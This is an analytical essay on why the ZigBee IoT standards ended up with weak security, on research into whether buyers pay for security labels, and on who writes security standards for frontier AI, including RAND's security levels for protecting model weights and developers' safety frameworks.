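Alfred also said that utilities would be able to disconnect customers remotely, and that nobody wanted "a bot propagating itself over the mesh network" and sending false commands to meters. His firm, which had edited ZigBee's security, was therefore warning publicly about a self-spreading attack eight years before researchers demonstrated the parts of such an attack on light bulbs.

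A utility bears more of the harm from weak security than a householder does. If a worm spreads from my lamp to my neighbour's, my neighbour bears part of the harm, but if it spreads from one meter to the next, the same utility has to deal with both. In the terms of the earlier worked example, much of the harm to outsiders, *e*, becomes part of the buyer's own loss, *b*. Utilities can also judge security better than householders, which raises *q*, the share of buyers who recognise it. Both differences increase the reward for security, so comparing Light Link with Smart Energy cannot show which mattered more.

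Professional buyers do not guarantee good security either. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, intervened in the country's £11.7 billion programme to put smart meters in every home. Computer Weekly's *Government warned of smart meter security threat back in 2012* repeats a Financial Times report in which an unnamed official said that every meter used the same encryption key. GCHQ pressed for this weakness to be repaired. Light Link had a similar weakness, though the report concerned the meter programme as a whole and not ZigBee itself.

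Matter is the hardest standard to reconcile with the view that uninformed consumers lead to weak standards. It is a newer standard from the same alliance, meant to let smart-home products from different manufacturers work together. Mandalari and Stocker describe it as industry-led and say that its security depends on certificate management and key distribution. They warn that smaller manufacturers may implement these mechanisms badly because they are complex. Even so, Matter's security design is much closer to Smart Energy's than to Light Link's.

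Consumers had not become good judges of security in the meantime. Many connected devices have no proper user interface, and Mandalari and Stocker observed in 2026 that this limits even sophisticated users who want to inspect what a device is doing. So a standards body can adopt stronger security while its buyers remain largely unable to judge it. A search found no account of who pressed for certificates in Matter. Embarrassment over the earlier attacks may have contributed, and so may the prospect of regulation. Members also have a commercial reason to want certificates, which can shut out uncertified products. The idea of a second phase may therefore have some merit after all, if it is applied to an alliance instead of a single company.

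### Other explanations for the same design

Cheap hardware is the most obvious rival explanation. Higginbotham (2015) wrote in *The wireless radio used in Philips Hue light bulbs is vulnerable* that most of the weaknesses came from trying not to add cost to the product or inconvenience its user or manufacturer. One example was the use of low-end radios that a thief could open to extract the keys.

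Cost was a constraint, but it did not rule out certificates. Certicom designed ZigBee's public-key protocols for small battery-powered devices, and Smart Energy products used them. The need for cheap hardware also explains why ZigBee had unauthenticated inter-PAN messages for devices such as the fridge-magnet display, but using those messages to join a network was a separate decision.

A light bulb also has no keyboard or screen. Install codes are a safe way around this, but they are a nuisance for the owner. A utility can include the extra step in an installation visit, but a family with twelve ceiling lights has to do it without help. Higginbotham thought people would not tolerate repeated requests from a device after installing it.

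This explanation is strong, and it undermines the claim that buyers were simply ignorant. Someone who understood touchlink perfectly might still choose it for a bedside lamp, because it is convenient and the likely loss is small. But the design was less secure than convenience required. Osram's later limits on touchlink removed much of the danger while preserving most of the convenience.

Backward compatibility explains why ZigBee 3.0 kept the leaked master key, but not why the Alliance first chose a master key for touchlink, when there were no existing Light Link products to stay compatible with.

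Touchlink came from a single member, Philips. A committee that receives a finished procedure from a leading manufacturer can publish sooner than one that has to invent its own, and its other members may hesitate to demand major changes. This may be one reason a weak design passed with little resistance, but confirming it would require the missing minutes.

### When can a standards body afford to be lenient?

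A company with a promising technology can often choose which standards body to take it to. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) studies that choice. In the model, the company wants an endorsement that will persuade people to adopt its technology. A strict body is less likely to endorse the technology, but its endorsement is more persuasive.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set out the basic version of the model. The benefit to users from adopting a standard is

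*U* = *a* + *b* + *c*

Here *a* is the known appeal of the proposal and *b* is its hidden quality, which only the standards body can investigate. The last term, *c*, is the value of any concessions to users, such as free use of the sponsor's patents. Concessions reduce the sponsor's profit, *π*. The body gives that profit a weight *α*, so a higher *α* means a body friendlier to sponsors. It endorses the proposal if

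*a* + *b* + *c* + *απ* ≥ 0

Users do not see *b*. They know only that the body endorsed the standard and how friendly the body is to sponsors. They adopt the standard if the average benefit of all the proposals such a body would endorse is at least zero. The sponsor therefore looks for the friendliest body whose endorsement will still persuade users to adopt the standard.

For example, suppose hidden quality *b* is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, the sponsor makes no concessions, and its profit from adoption is 1. If the known appeal is −0.2, users will adopt only if endorsed proposals have an average hidden quality of at least 0.2. A body can achieve this by rejecting everything below −0.6, because the values from −0.6 to 1 average 0.2. It then rejects 20% of proposals, and its *α* is 0.8. If the known appeal is −0.4, users need an average of 0.4, so the body has to reject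 everything below −0.2, or 40% of proposals, and *α* falls to 0.6. If the appeal is zero or more, users will adopt the standard even if the body endorses everything.

So the model predicts strict standards bodies where a sponsor has to win over doubtful users, and lenient ones where the technology is already attractive. It also predicts that sponsors of weaker proposals have to make larger concessions. Chiao and colleagues tested these predictions on a database of nearly 60 standards bodies. Bodies more oriented towards sponsors demanded fewer concessions. More mature technologies, which the researchers expected to be more attractive, tended to go to these bodies. The concessions they measured were patent-licensing terms, so the results support the general mechanism but do not test whether it applies to security.

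The model fits the difference between ZigBee's standards fairly well. Famous lighting brands backed Light Link in a promising market, so it could succeed without a reputation for strict security. Smart Energy had to satisfy utilities that were writing their own requirements. The model also suggests why alliance members might not agree on a strict rule for everyone, since the owner of an attractive technology can take it to a more lenient standards body.

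Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005) reach a related result in *Certifying New Technologies*. In their simple setting, a standards body certifies effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. In both models, users understand whose interests the body favors. In practice, a utility could find out, but few people buying a light bulb would know who the Alliance's promoters were, and these buyers may trust its logo more than they should.

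The basic model also leaves out harm to outsiders. The working-paper version, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, claims that regulation cannot improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive. Because of the omission, that claim would not directly apply to a worm that spreads to the neighbours' lamps.

It is also unclear whether Light Link's users were households or manufacturers. The Alliance had to persuade manufacturers first, because households could not buy a compatible dimmer until a manufacturer decided to make one. Manufacturers benefited from a simple joining procedure, and strict security added to their expenses. A standards body that cared only about users in this sense could still have approved touchlink.

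## Do IoT buyers pay for security when they can see it?

The argument about ZigBee starts from the premise that buyers cannot judge security and so do not pay for it. The shorter version, "buyers do not reward security", runs together three different claims:

- Buyers do not care about security, and would not pay for it even if they understood exactly what they were getting.
- Buyers care, but they cannot tell a secure device from an insecure one.
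- Buyers care about harm to themselves, but not about the harm their devices do to other people.

Better information would solve the problem only if buyers care about security but cannot tell which products are secure. Researchers still confuse this with the claim that buyers do not care. *Large-Scale (Semi-)Automated Security Assessment of Consumer IoT Devices* (2025) says consumers are rarely willing to spend more on secure products, then suggests that they might be if they could easily assess security. Both statements can be true, but only if buyers are unwilling because they lack that information.

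### What buyers think about before they buy

For *Exploring How Privacy and Security Factor into IoT Device Purchase Behavior*, Emami-Naeini, Dixon and colleagues (2019) interviewed 24 people who had each bought at least one connected device. They asked about the purchase and any later worries before mentioning privacy or security. Eight of the 24 had weighed privacy or security when comparing products. Eleven more became concerned only after buying, typically because of a news report, a remark from a friend or odd behaviour by the device. The other five were not worried about their devices.

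Those who had looked for security information before buying found it difficult or impossible to get. Once the interviewers raised the subject, almost everyone expressed concern, and almost everyone said they would pay 10% to 30% more for a device that came with such information. That answer is weak evidence, because no money was at stake and they had just spent half an hour discussing privacy. It is better evidence that, earlier in the interview, about half of the buyers brought up privacy or security themselves when asked about any problems with their devices.

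Concern also depended on the product. In a follow-up survey, 200 people rated how much security would influence a purchase, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a lot). The average was 4.03 for a security camera, 3.47 for a thermostat and 2.52 for a toothbrush. The survey did not include light bulbs, but most people would probably rate them nearer the toothbrush because they have no lens or microphone. The claim that buyers do not care about security may therefore be partly true of light bulbs, the product that made ZigBee's weaknesses famous. However, buyers who are unconcerned about an insecure bulb may not know that it can hold the same network key as the front-door lock.

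### What people choose when a label is in front of them

If researchers ask people whether security is important, most will say yes. Conjoint analysis, a standard market research method, avoids asking directly. Researchers describe made-up products by a few attributes, such as price and colour, show several at a time, and ask which one, if any, the person would buy. The choices show what people will give up to get something else, and after many rounds researchers use a statistical model to score each version of each attribute.

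An attribute's *relative importance* is the gap between its best and worst scores, divided by the sum of these gaps across all attributes. Suppose a product's score rises by 4 points from the worst price to the best, 3 from no updates to long-lasting updates, and 1 from the least popular colour to the most popular. The relative importance of updates is then 3/8, or 37.5%.

*Security Update Labels* (Morgner, Mai and colleagues, 2019) used this method with more than 1,400 people. Morgner and Benenson, who had blamed uninformed consumers for ZigBee's weaknesses, both worked on the study, which tested what consumers would do if they were informed. Its proposed label gave the date until which the manufacturer guaranteed security updates, and how quickly it promised to fix a reported flaw.

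The guarantee of updates accounted for 8% to 35% of the choice, depending on how risky people considered the type of product. It accounted for 31% for a product they saw as high-risk, at least twice as much as other attributes, and 20% for one they saw as low-risk. The promised speed of repair accounted for a further 7% to 25%, and people preferred a wait of 10 days to one of 30.

These percentages depend on which alternatives the researchers offered. If the prices had varied more widely, price would have taken a larger share. A relative importance of 31% does not mean that anyone would pay 31% more. Participants also saw the update guarantee among a handful of facts, where it is hard to miss, while a real product page may have dozens.

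Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of IoT Security Labelling on Consumer Product Choice*, compared seven labels of different types. They recruited 3,000 UK adults and dropped 82 who failed attention checks. Each participant saw only one of the labels and made 20 choices, covering two of four products: security cameras, smart TVs, wearables and thermostats. Every choice offered three devices and the option of buying none. The devices differed in price, features (standard or premium) and whether they carried the label. The table shows how each label changed the odds of choosing a device, averaged over the four products.

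| Label | Odds of choosing the device, relative to no label |
|---|---|
| Long update support, no data sharing, security icon | 5.46 |
| Long update support, no data sharing | 5.21 |
| Grade A on a scale from A to G | 3.56 |
| Seal of approval | 3.09 |
| Grade D | 2.22 |
| Short update support, data shared with third parties | 2.09 |
| Grade G | 0.84 |

Premium features multiplied the odds of someone choosing a device by almost 12, so on average they mattered more than any label. Still, the choices implied that people would pay about £42 more for a camera with the most effective label, when the cheapest camera on offer cost about £100, and £91 more for a TV, when the cheapest cost about £351. Johnson and colleagues warned participants that people tend to overstate such amounts, but nobody had to spend any money, so the true figures are probably lower.

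The bottom half of the table weakens the case that labels will reward good security. A label showing short update support and data sharing still doubled the odds of a sale, as did a mediocre grade D. Participants who saw these labels never saw a better one, so they could compare the device only with unlabelled ones. They seem to have rewarded the presence of a label more than its contents. Only the worst grade made people less likely to buy, and that effect was clearly distinguishable from chance only for cameras.

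### An experiment with money at stake

In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2023) sought more honest answers by running an incentive-compatible experiment, in which participants do best by telling the truth. They told 180 people in the United States that they could earn a discount coupon for a forthcoming $60 device, either a smart speaker or a smoke detector.

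Participants worked down a table of choices. One option in every row might be a $35 coupon for a version that would get no security updates. The alternative was a coupon for a version with automatic updates, worth $35 in the first row and $5 less in each later row, down to $10. Someone who would accept $20 off the version with updates, but not $15 off, values the updates at between $15 and $20. The researchers promised to pick one row at random and honour the participant's choice in it, so a false answer could only leave the participant with a coupon they liked less. (The product did not exist. The researchers explained the deception afterwards and paid each participant $10.)

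In the first phase, 130 people valued one improvement at a time:

- Automatic updates were worth about $12 more than no updates, and about $6 more than updates the owner had to install.
- A password was worth about $13 more than no control over who could use the device.
- Storing data online without the owner's identity attached was worth about $13 more than storing it with the identity.

These premiums are roughly a fifth of the device's price, in the middle of the range the 2019 interviewees gave. But participants would not pay more for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, than for a password alone. They recognised that it was safer but thought it too much trouble. Touchlink has been defended on similar grounds, that informed buyers might choose it anyway for its convenience.

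The other 50 people compared whole labels covering five security and privacy practices. On average, they would pay $33.63 more for a speaker with the most protective label than for one with no information, and $38.36 more than for one with the least protective label. They would pay $22.83 more for a speaker with no information than for one with the least protective label.

The dollar amounts are inconsistent. If the best label is worth $33.63 more than no information, and no information is worth $22.83 more than the worst label, the best label should be worth about $56 more than the worst. The price table stopped at $45, so it could not have captured a difference that large. The direction of the results is more trustworthy than the amounts.

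The participants were also unusually well informed. In the first phase, 60% of people's definitions of "no access control" were wrong, mostly because they thought it meant that the manufacturer had no control over the device. The researchers then supplied the right definitions, and in the second phase they analysed only people who had correctly answered every question about what the labels meant. This brought *q*, the share of buyers in the earlier worked example who recognise good security, close to 1 before the researchers measured what buyers would pay. People who had defined the terms correctly without help would pay about $4 more than people who had not, which suggests that an ordinary shopper reading the same label without help would pay less.

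Given the preference for no information over bad information, a manufacturer with poor security does better by leaving the label off, if the law allows it. Fifteen of the 50 participants said they would assume that an unlabelled device was much like others on the market.

### What Dutch shoppers bought

*IoT Market Dynamics* (Vetrivel, Bouwmeester et al., 2024) examined actual sales. The Consumentenbond, a Dutch consumer association, provided laboratory ratings for 469 cameras, printers, smart speakers and smart watches. The security and privacy rating ran from 1 to 10 and drew on tests of passwords, updates, known vulnerabilities and data sharing, among other things. A leading Dutch online shop, which asked not to be named, supplied monthly sales and average prices from January 2019 to August 2023 for 385 of these devices.

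Security ratings alone had almost no relationship with sales, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A relationship appeared only in a regression, a statistical model that here held constant the price, the association's overall rating, customers' star ratings and the number of customer reviews. In that model, a device that scored one standard deviation higher on security and privacy, about 1.5 points, sold 56% more. An overall rating one standard deviation higher went with only 17% more sales.

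The advantage shrank as prices rose. Let *s* be the number of standard deviations by which a device's security rating exceeds the average, and *p* the same for its price. For a device with an average overall rating, the part of the model that involves security multiplies expected sales by

1.56^*s* × 0.80^(*s* × *p*)

The average price was €179, with a standard deviation of about €113. For a device costing €66, one step up in security goes with 95% more sales. The increase is 56% at €179, 25% at €292, and zero at about €404. A higher price also reduces sales directly, by 27% per standard deviation. A device one step better on security and one standard deviation more expensive would therefore sell about 9% fewer units than the average device. Vetrivel and colleagues conclude that a manufacturer gains if it can improve security without raising the price much.

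They also looked at whether product pages stated how long a device would receive updates. Sellers had agreed to state this after the Dutch consumer authority intervened in 2020. Three years later, only 22% of the listings on the Dutch shop's site and 12% on Amazon's Dutch site gave complete information. One Amazon listing gave 2099 as the end date for updates. Of the 417 listings that appeared on both sites, 18 had complete information on both, and the update periods never matched.

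Devices with complete information on the Dutch shop's pages sold 69% more, other things being equal, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Its *p*-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if no real one existed, was 0.065. Complete information on Amazon's pages had no detectable link with the Dutch shop's sales. The price pattern also lost statistical significance once the model included update information.

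Vetrivel and colleagues stress that they found correlations and did not show that security caused the extra sales. If it did, buyers must have known which devices were secure. They could not have learned this from other customers' star ratings, which had no overall relationship with the security rating. Some may have followed the association's advice, since about 5% of Dutch households are members. But the model did not include brand or how long a device had been on sale. A famous company may have both a better security team and a bigger advertising budget, so buyers might have chosen the secure device for its name or prominence without considering security.

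The 56% figure also depends on holding the number of reviews constant. Before the researchers added review counts to the model, the figure was 24%, with a *p*-value of 0.053. Reviews are partly a result of sales, because buyers write the reviews, and the two had a correlation of 0.80 on the Dutch shop's site. Comparing devices with the same number of reviews is therefore close to comparing devices with the same sales, and any remaining difference may depend more on who writes reviews than on who values security.

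Smart speakers are a counterexample in the same data. Four models made up about 56% of speaker sales, although they cost more and had worse security ratings than the average speaker. Vetrivel and colleagues suggest that people pay more for speakers that work with products they already own, which would fit Anderson's account of why compatibility beats security.

The sales data count against the extreme view that secure devices sell worse because security slows their makers down, but they cannot establish that buyers reward security. A retailer could settle the question by showing a security label to randomly chosen visitors and comparing their purchases with everyone else's. *Stay Smart*, by the Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government, found that a high security level or a distant expiry date made people more likely to choose a device, and recommended a trial with a retailer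 as the next step. A search found no such trial from 2025 or 2026.

### Can buyers tell a good label from a bad one?

More recently, researchers have instead studied which labels people trust and understand. In *IoT labels' impact on security and privacy concerns*, Chiang, Emami-Naeini and Cobb analysed answers from 179 people in the United States. Each read about a labelling scheme and then saw a picture of a boxed smart speaker, with or without the label. The label made people less worried about both security and privacy. The effect was not detectably different when an independent laboratory had tested the product than when the manufacturer had vouched for it.

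Each version of the survey had only about 26 respondents, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. It also measured worry instead of purchases. But if buyers do treat the two labels alike, a manufacturer has no reason to pay for laboratory testing, and the lemons problem returns, now with labels instead of devices. Chiang and colleagues note that the US Government Accountability Office once obtained Energy Star certificates, meant for energy-efficient products, for fake products including a petrol-powered alarm clock.

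More detail on the label may not help buyers. Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, asked 500 people to choose light bulbs, cameras and thermostats using four label designs. Participants first expected the labels with the most information to be the most useful. After using the labels to compare products, their preferences shifted towards those that took less effort to read.

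### Harm to other people

Almost none of this research can test whether buyers care only about themselves. A guarantee of updates protects the owner's data and makes the device harder to use in an attack on somebody else. Someone who pays $12 for updates might be paying for either benefit. One participant in the coupon experiment preferred the best label because "It protects me and my information".

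One older study separated the benefits of security to the user from its benefits to others. Rowe and Wood (2013), in *Are home internet users willing to pay ISPs for improvements in cyber security?*, used conjoint analysis to ask American internet users what they would accept from their internet provider in return for better security. The possible benefits included a lower risk of identity theft, of the user's own computer crashing, and of the user's poor security affecting others. People were willing to accept higher prices, compulsory training and interruptions to their service for each of these benefits, including the lower risk to others.

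That is evidence against the strict version of the claim, and against Varian's guess that computer owners would pay almost nothing to protect others. But the choice was hypothetical, and people like to say they would pay to help others. The researchers also told participants about the risk to others, which the labels in the later studies left out. Buyers who have never heard that a camera can take part in an attack have no reason to pay to protect others from one. And being willing to pay something for other people's safety is still far from being willing to pay the full cost of the harm, which removing the externality would require.

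### What remains of the premise

Of the three claims, "buyers do not care" has the least support. In every experiment, people gave up money or features for security once someone had pointed it out. They gave up less for products they thought harmless, and nothing when the security was a nuisance to use. "Buyers cannot tell" has the most support. Shoppers could not find the information, sellers left it off their pages, and customers' star ratings did not correlate with laboratory test results. The claim that buyers care only about themselves is probably too strong, but Rowe and Wood give little reason to think that buyers would cover the full cost to others.

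The first premise of the ZigBee argument therefore holds in a market without good information, such as the one in which people bought Light Link bulbs, but it should be less true wherever buyers get information that they understand and have reason to believe.

But a weak standard is harder for buyers to punish than a weak product. The labels in these studies help people choose between devices that differ, such as one with five years of promised updates and one with none. An honest label would have shown the same flaw, the shared master key, on every certified Light Link bulb, because no manufacturer could have removed the key and kept its certification. Buyers could have rewarded better security only by choosing a different standard, which would also have meant replacing the hub and every bulb they already owned.

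## Who writes the standards for frontier AI, and what security do they require?

If buyers cannot punish a weak standard, its security depends heavily on who writes it. One alliance wrote ZigBee's single set of specifications, while standards for frontier AI come from official standards committees, a US government agency, an industry group, a European code of practice and documents that developers write for themselves.

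Few of these are product standards like ZigBee's. The general documents on AI security are mostly process standards, like ISO/IEC 27001. The nearest AI equivalents to ZigBee are protocols such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to outside tools and data.

| Document | Who writes it | Who votes | Cost of taking part | Binding? | What it demands on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
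| ISO/IEC 42001 | Experts from national standards bodies | National bodies, equally | Set by each national body | No, but firms can be certified | The organisation assesses its own risks and chooses controls |
| EU standards from the committee JTC 21 | Experts from national standards bodies | National bodies of 34 countries | Set by each national body | No, but following an accepted standard counts as complying with the law | A draft covers attacks specific to AI |
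| ETSI EN 304 223 | Members of ETSI, the European telecoms standards institute | National bodies | A fee that rises with turnover | No | 13 principles, from assessing threats to disposing of models safely |
| NIST's AI framework and draft security profile | NIST staff | Nobody, but anyone can comment | Free | No | Voluntary goals and controls |
| Frontier Model Forum papers | Leading AI developers | No public vote | Open only to such developers | No | Advice on good practice |
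| Developers' safety frameworks | Each developer | The developer alone | Closed to outsiders | Mainly as a public promise | Stronger protection for more dangerous models |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Independent experts | Nobody; companies choose whether to sign | Free | On companies that sign | The developer names its attackers and protects its model weights |

### Committees of national delegates

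ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, does for AI roughly what ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. A company sets up a management system, an auditor inspects it, and the company can show customers a certificate. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI gives every national delegation an equal vote, but it is slow. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, it acts on its members' proposals and typically revises a standard every five years. Most of its standards are behind a paywall.

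Companies assess their own risks under ISO/IEC 42001, so two certified companies can defend against very different attackers. ISO and IEC have been working on more specific guidance about attacks on AI, ISO/IEC 27090, but it was still a draft in May 2026.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and leaves the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and they gave the job to a joint committee called JTC 21. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but once the Commission accepts one and publishes its reference, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

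The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had considered adopting 42001 for the Act's rules on quality management. This would have been quicker, but the Commission rejected it because the international standard and the Act differed too much in what they meant by "risk" and in what the management system was for. JTC 21 wrote its own standard, EN 18286, instead. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first standard supporting the Act, and it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

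The cybersecurity standard is further behind. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists publication for January 2027.

Delays led CEN and CENELEC to take shortcuts. Normally a draft goes to public comment and a first vote, the committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies vote again. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional rule under which a draft that passes the first vote can skip the second, in which case comments are left for the next version. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) adds that the organisations' technical board asked for small drafting groups of experts who were already active.

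ZigBee's designers hurried because of the market, and JTC 21 because of a legal deadline. Hurrying for either reason can leave a security objection unanswered when products start to follow the standard.

### How many seats does industry hold?

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, and under CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct, participants may not reveal one another's identity or employer without consent. Hallensleben (2025), then the committee's chair, said it had about 200 experts from some 25 countries, with more than 1,000 experts working at national level.

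Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) tried to work out who they were. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched social media and public documents and found 143 people who said they took part:

- 54 worked for companies (38%).
- 24 worked for consultancies (17%).
- 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%).
- 13 came from civil society (9%).

Companies and consultancies made up 55%. The Commission holds no official statistics, but cited a survey that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group began in March 2025. In that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

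The two findings seem to conflict, but consultants may explain the difference. If Corporate Europe Observatory had counted only company employees as industry, 62% of its sample would have fallen outside industry. It would count a consultant as industry even if they had ticked "independent" in the survey. Neither method is very reliable, since the count depends on who advertises their committee work online and the survey depends on who answers it.

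Large companies also gain influence in some ways that headcounts don't show. A company with offices in several EU countries can join several national bodies, each of which can send experts. One anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had seen people from seven countries support the same point, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standards work, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the starting text, and will find the finished standard easier to meet.

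Still, the committee is more open than the ZigBee Alliance, which charged members heavily for a final say. The EU pays consumer groups and trade unions to take part. It grants an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, and €366,000 to the trade unions, for standards work of all kinds. A small-business association leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk and quality management. These groups can shape drafts, but national bodies cast the votes.

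The campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman noted that the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before accepting it, but encouraged the Commission to press for more openness.

Industry's large share does not necessarily make the security requirements weaker. The companies on JTC 21 include makers of medical devices and telecoms equipment, and many such firms will buy AI models from someone else, so they have a reason to want secure suppliers. By contrast, most of the companies that wrote Light Link would have had to pay for better security.

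### Do the standards name an attacker?

Some of the AI documents describe who might attack a system or what needs protection, unlike the IoT specifications that Morgner and Benenson examined.

The draft European cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), does much better than Light Link. It covers five main kinds of trouble:

- Data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data used to train a model.
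- Model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with ready-made components used in training.
- Adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.
- Confidentiality attacks, which extract secrets such as training data or model parameters.
- Flaws in the model itself.

For most of these, the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks. A compulsory annex lists AI-specific assets. Providers must identify the threats and vulnerabilities relevant to their own systems. The clause on adversarial testing covers what the attacker is assumed to know.

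But the draft leaves conventional cybersecurity, meaning the protection of the servers, networks and accounts that AI runs on, to other standards. The draft's "confidentiality attacks" exploit a system's outputs, responses or interfaces, as when somebody reconstructs a model by sending it huge numbers of questions. Using an engineer's stolen password to copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a conventional attack, so defending against it falls under those other standards.

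The draft is also meant for high-risk systems, so a frontier model comes within its scope mainly when somebody builds the model into one. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", a provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible in a young field, but it makes the standard's strictness depend on who reads the justification.

ETSI's standard, which grew out of a British government code of practice, is broader: it covers infrastructure, suppliers, updates and monitoring as well as the model. It requires developers to assess threats and to identify and protect their assets, including models, data and prompts, but lets them decide how strong an attacker to prepare for. This is hard to avoid in a baseline that has to suit both a small firm with a customer-service chatbot and a frontier laboratory.

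NIST, the US standards agency, takes a similar approach. Its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 treats security as one of several qualities of trustworthy AI, and NIST has been adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems. NIST (2025) also published a draft cybersecurity profile for AI and took comments until the end of January 2026. Organisations choose the parts of these documents that suit them, so a company can follow NIST's guidance without promising to stop a particular kind of attacker.

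The Frontier Model Forum most resembles the ZigBee Alliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and only companies that build frontier models can join. It publishes papers on security practice, among other subjects. Unlike the Alliance, it doesn't certify products, so buyers are unlikely to mistake its logo for a finding that a model is secure.

### RAND's five security levels

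*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because they combine everything that makes a frontier model expensive. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and can run the model without restrictions or monitoring for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

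Each security level describes the kind of attack that a company could probably stop:

| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough limit of the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
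| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

The ZigBee attack shows why money alone is a poor measure of an attacker's capability. The equipment used to recover the Philips Hue update key cost a few hundred dollars, well within the budget for SL1, but the people using it were much more skilled than amateurs. RAND therefore also categorizes attackers by skill, time and existing access.

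To work out what each level requires, RAND's researchers listed the ways of stealing weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, puts the number at 38. The researchers included a method if they could document its real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts reported uses that were not public. They then estimated which attackers could carry out each method and recommended defences for each level.

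Those estimates came from interviews and workshops with 32 experts, most of whom commented on fewer than half of the methods. RAND averaged their answers and reports that the experts sometimes disagreed significantly. So SL3 is an informed judgement, rather than a laboratory result, about which defences would probably be enough.

Fourteen of the 32 worked at frontier AI companies, and RAND still concluded that adequate security might need investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". Industry expertise therefore did not prevent a demanding conclusion, but RAND's researchers wrote the report and the companies had no vote on it.

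The levels cover only theft, copying or imitation of weights. They don't cover tampering with a model, misusing it through its ordinary interface, or stealing the research knowledge behind it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since proposed five similar levels for that knowledge, which is harder to protect than weights because someone can pass it on in a short conversation.

### What developers have promised

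A developer's safety framework typically lists dangerous capabilities, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon. It sets a threshold for each and states what precautions the company will take when a model crosses it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks and to invest in protecting unreleased model weights.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refer directly to RAND's levels. They recommend SL2 for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. According to the framework, however, such protection reduces the danger to society only if other developers match it, so whether Google DeepMind adopts the measures may depend on whether they do.

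That condition is relevant to the fourth premise of the ZigBee argument, that firms which would skimp on security in their own products also approve a weak standard. Google DeepMind in effect said it might accept a level of security if its rivals did too, and a common standard could assure it that they would. Its framework is thus some evidence that frontier developers might support a stricter rule for everyone than they would follow alone, though a recommendation commits a company to much less than a vote for a binding rule.

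Anthropic wrote its own security levels and first applied the one it calls ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, among others, but not state programmes that singled the company out. It is close to RAND's SL3, except in its treatment of insiders. Shortly before applying the standard, Anthropic narrowed it so that it no longer covered threats from insiders who had access to systems that process model weights.

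OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 instead lists types of security control that a model with "High" capabilities needs, such as access management and layered defences. It is hard to tell which attackers OpenAI expects these controls to stop.

All of these are statements of intent, and it is harder to find out what level a company has actually reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, could give only a personal estimate because the information was not public.

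The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes the promises somewhat more uniform. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with comments from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

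Under that chapter, a developer must write a safety and security framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office. The developer must also set a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop, which must include insiders, outside attackers not backed by a state, and any others it expects. An appendix describes measures to protect unreleased weights, from controlling access to screening for insider threats. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download, since stealing it would gain an attacker little.

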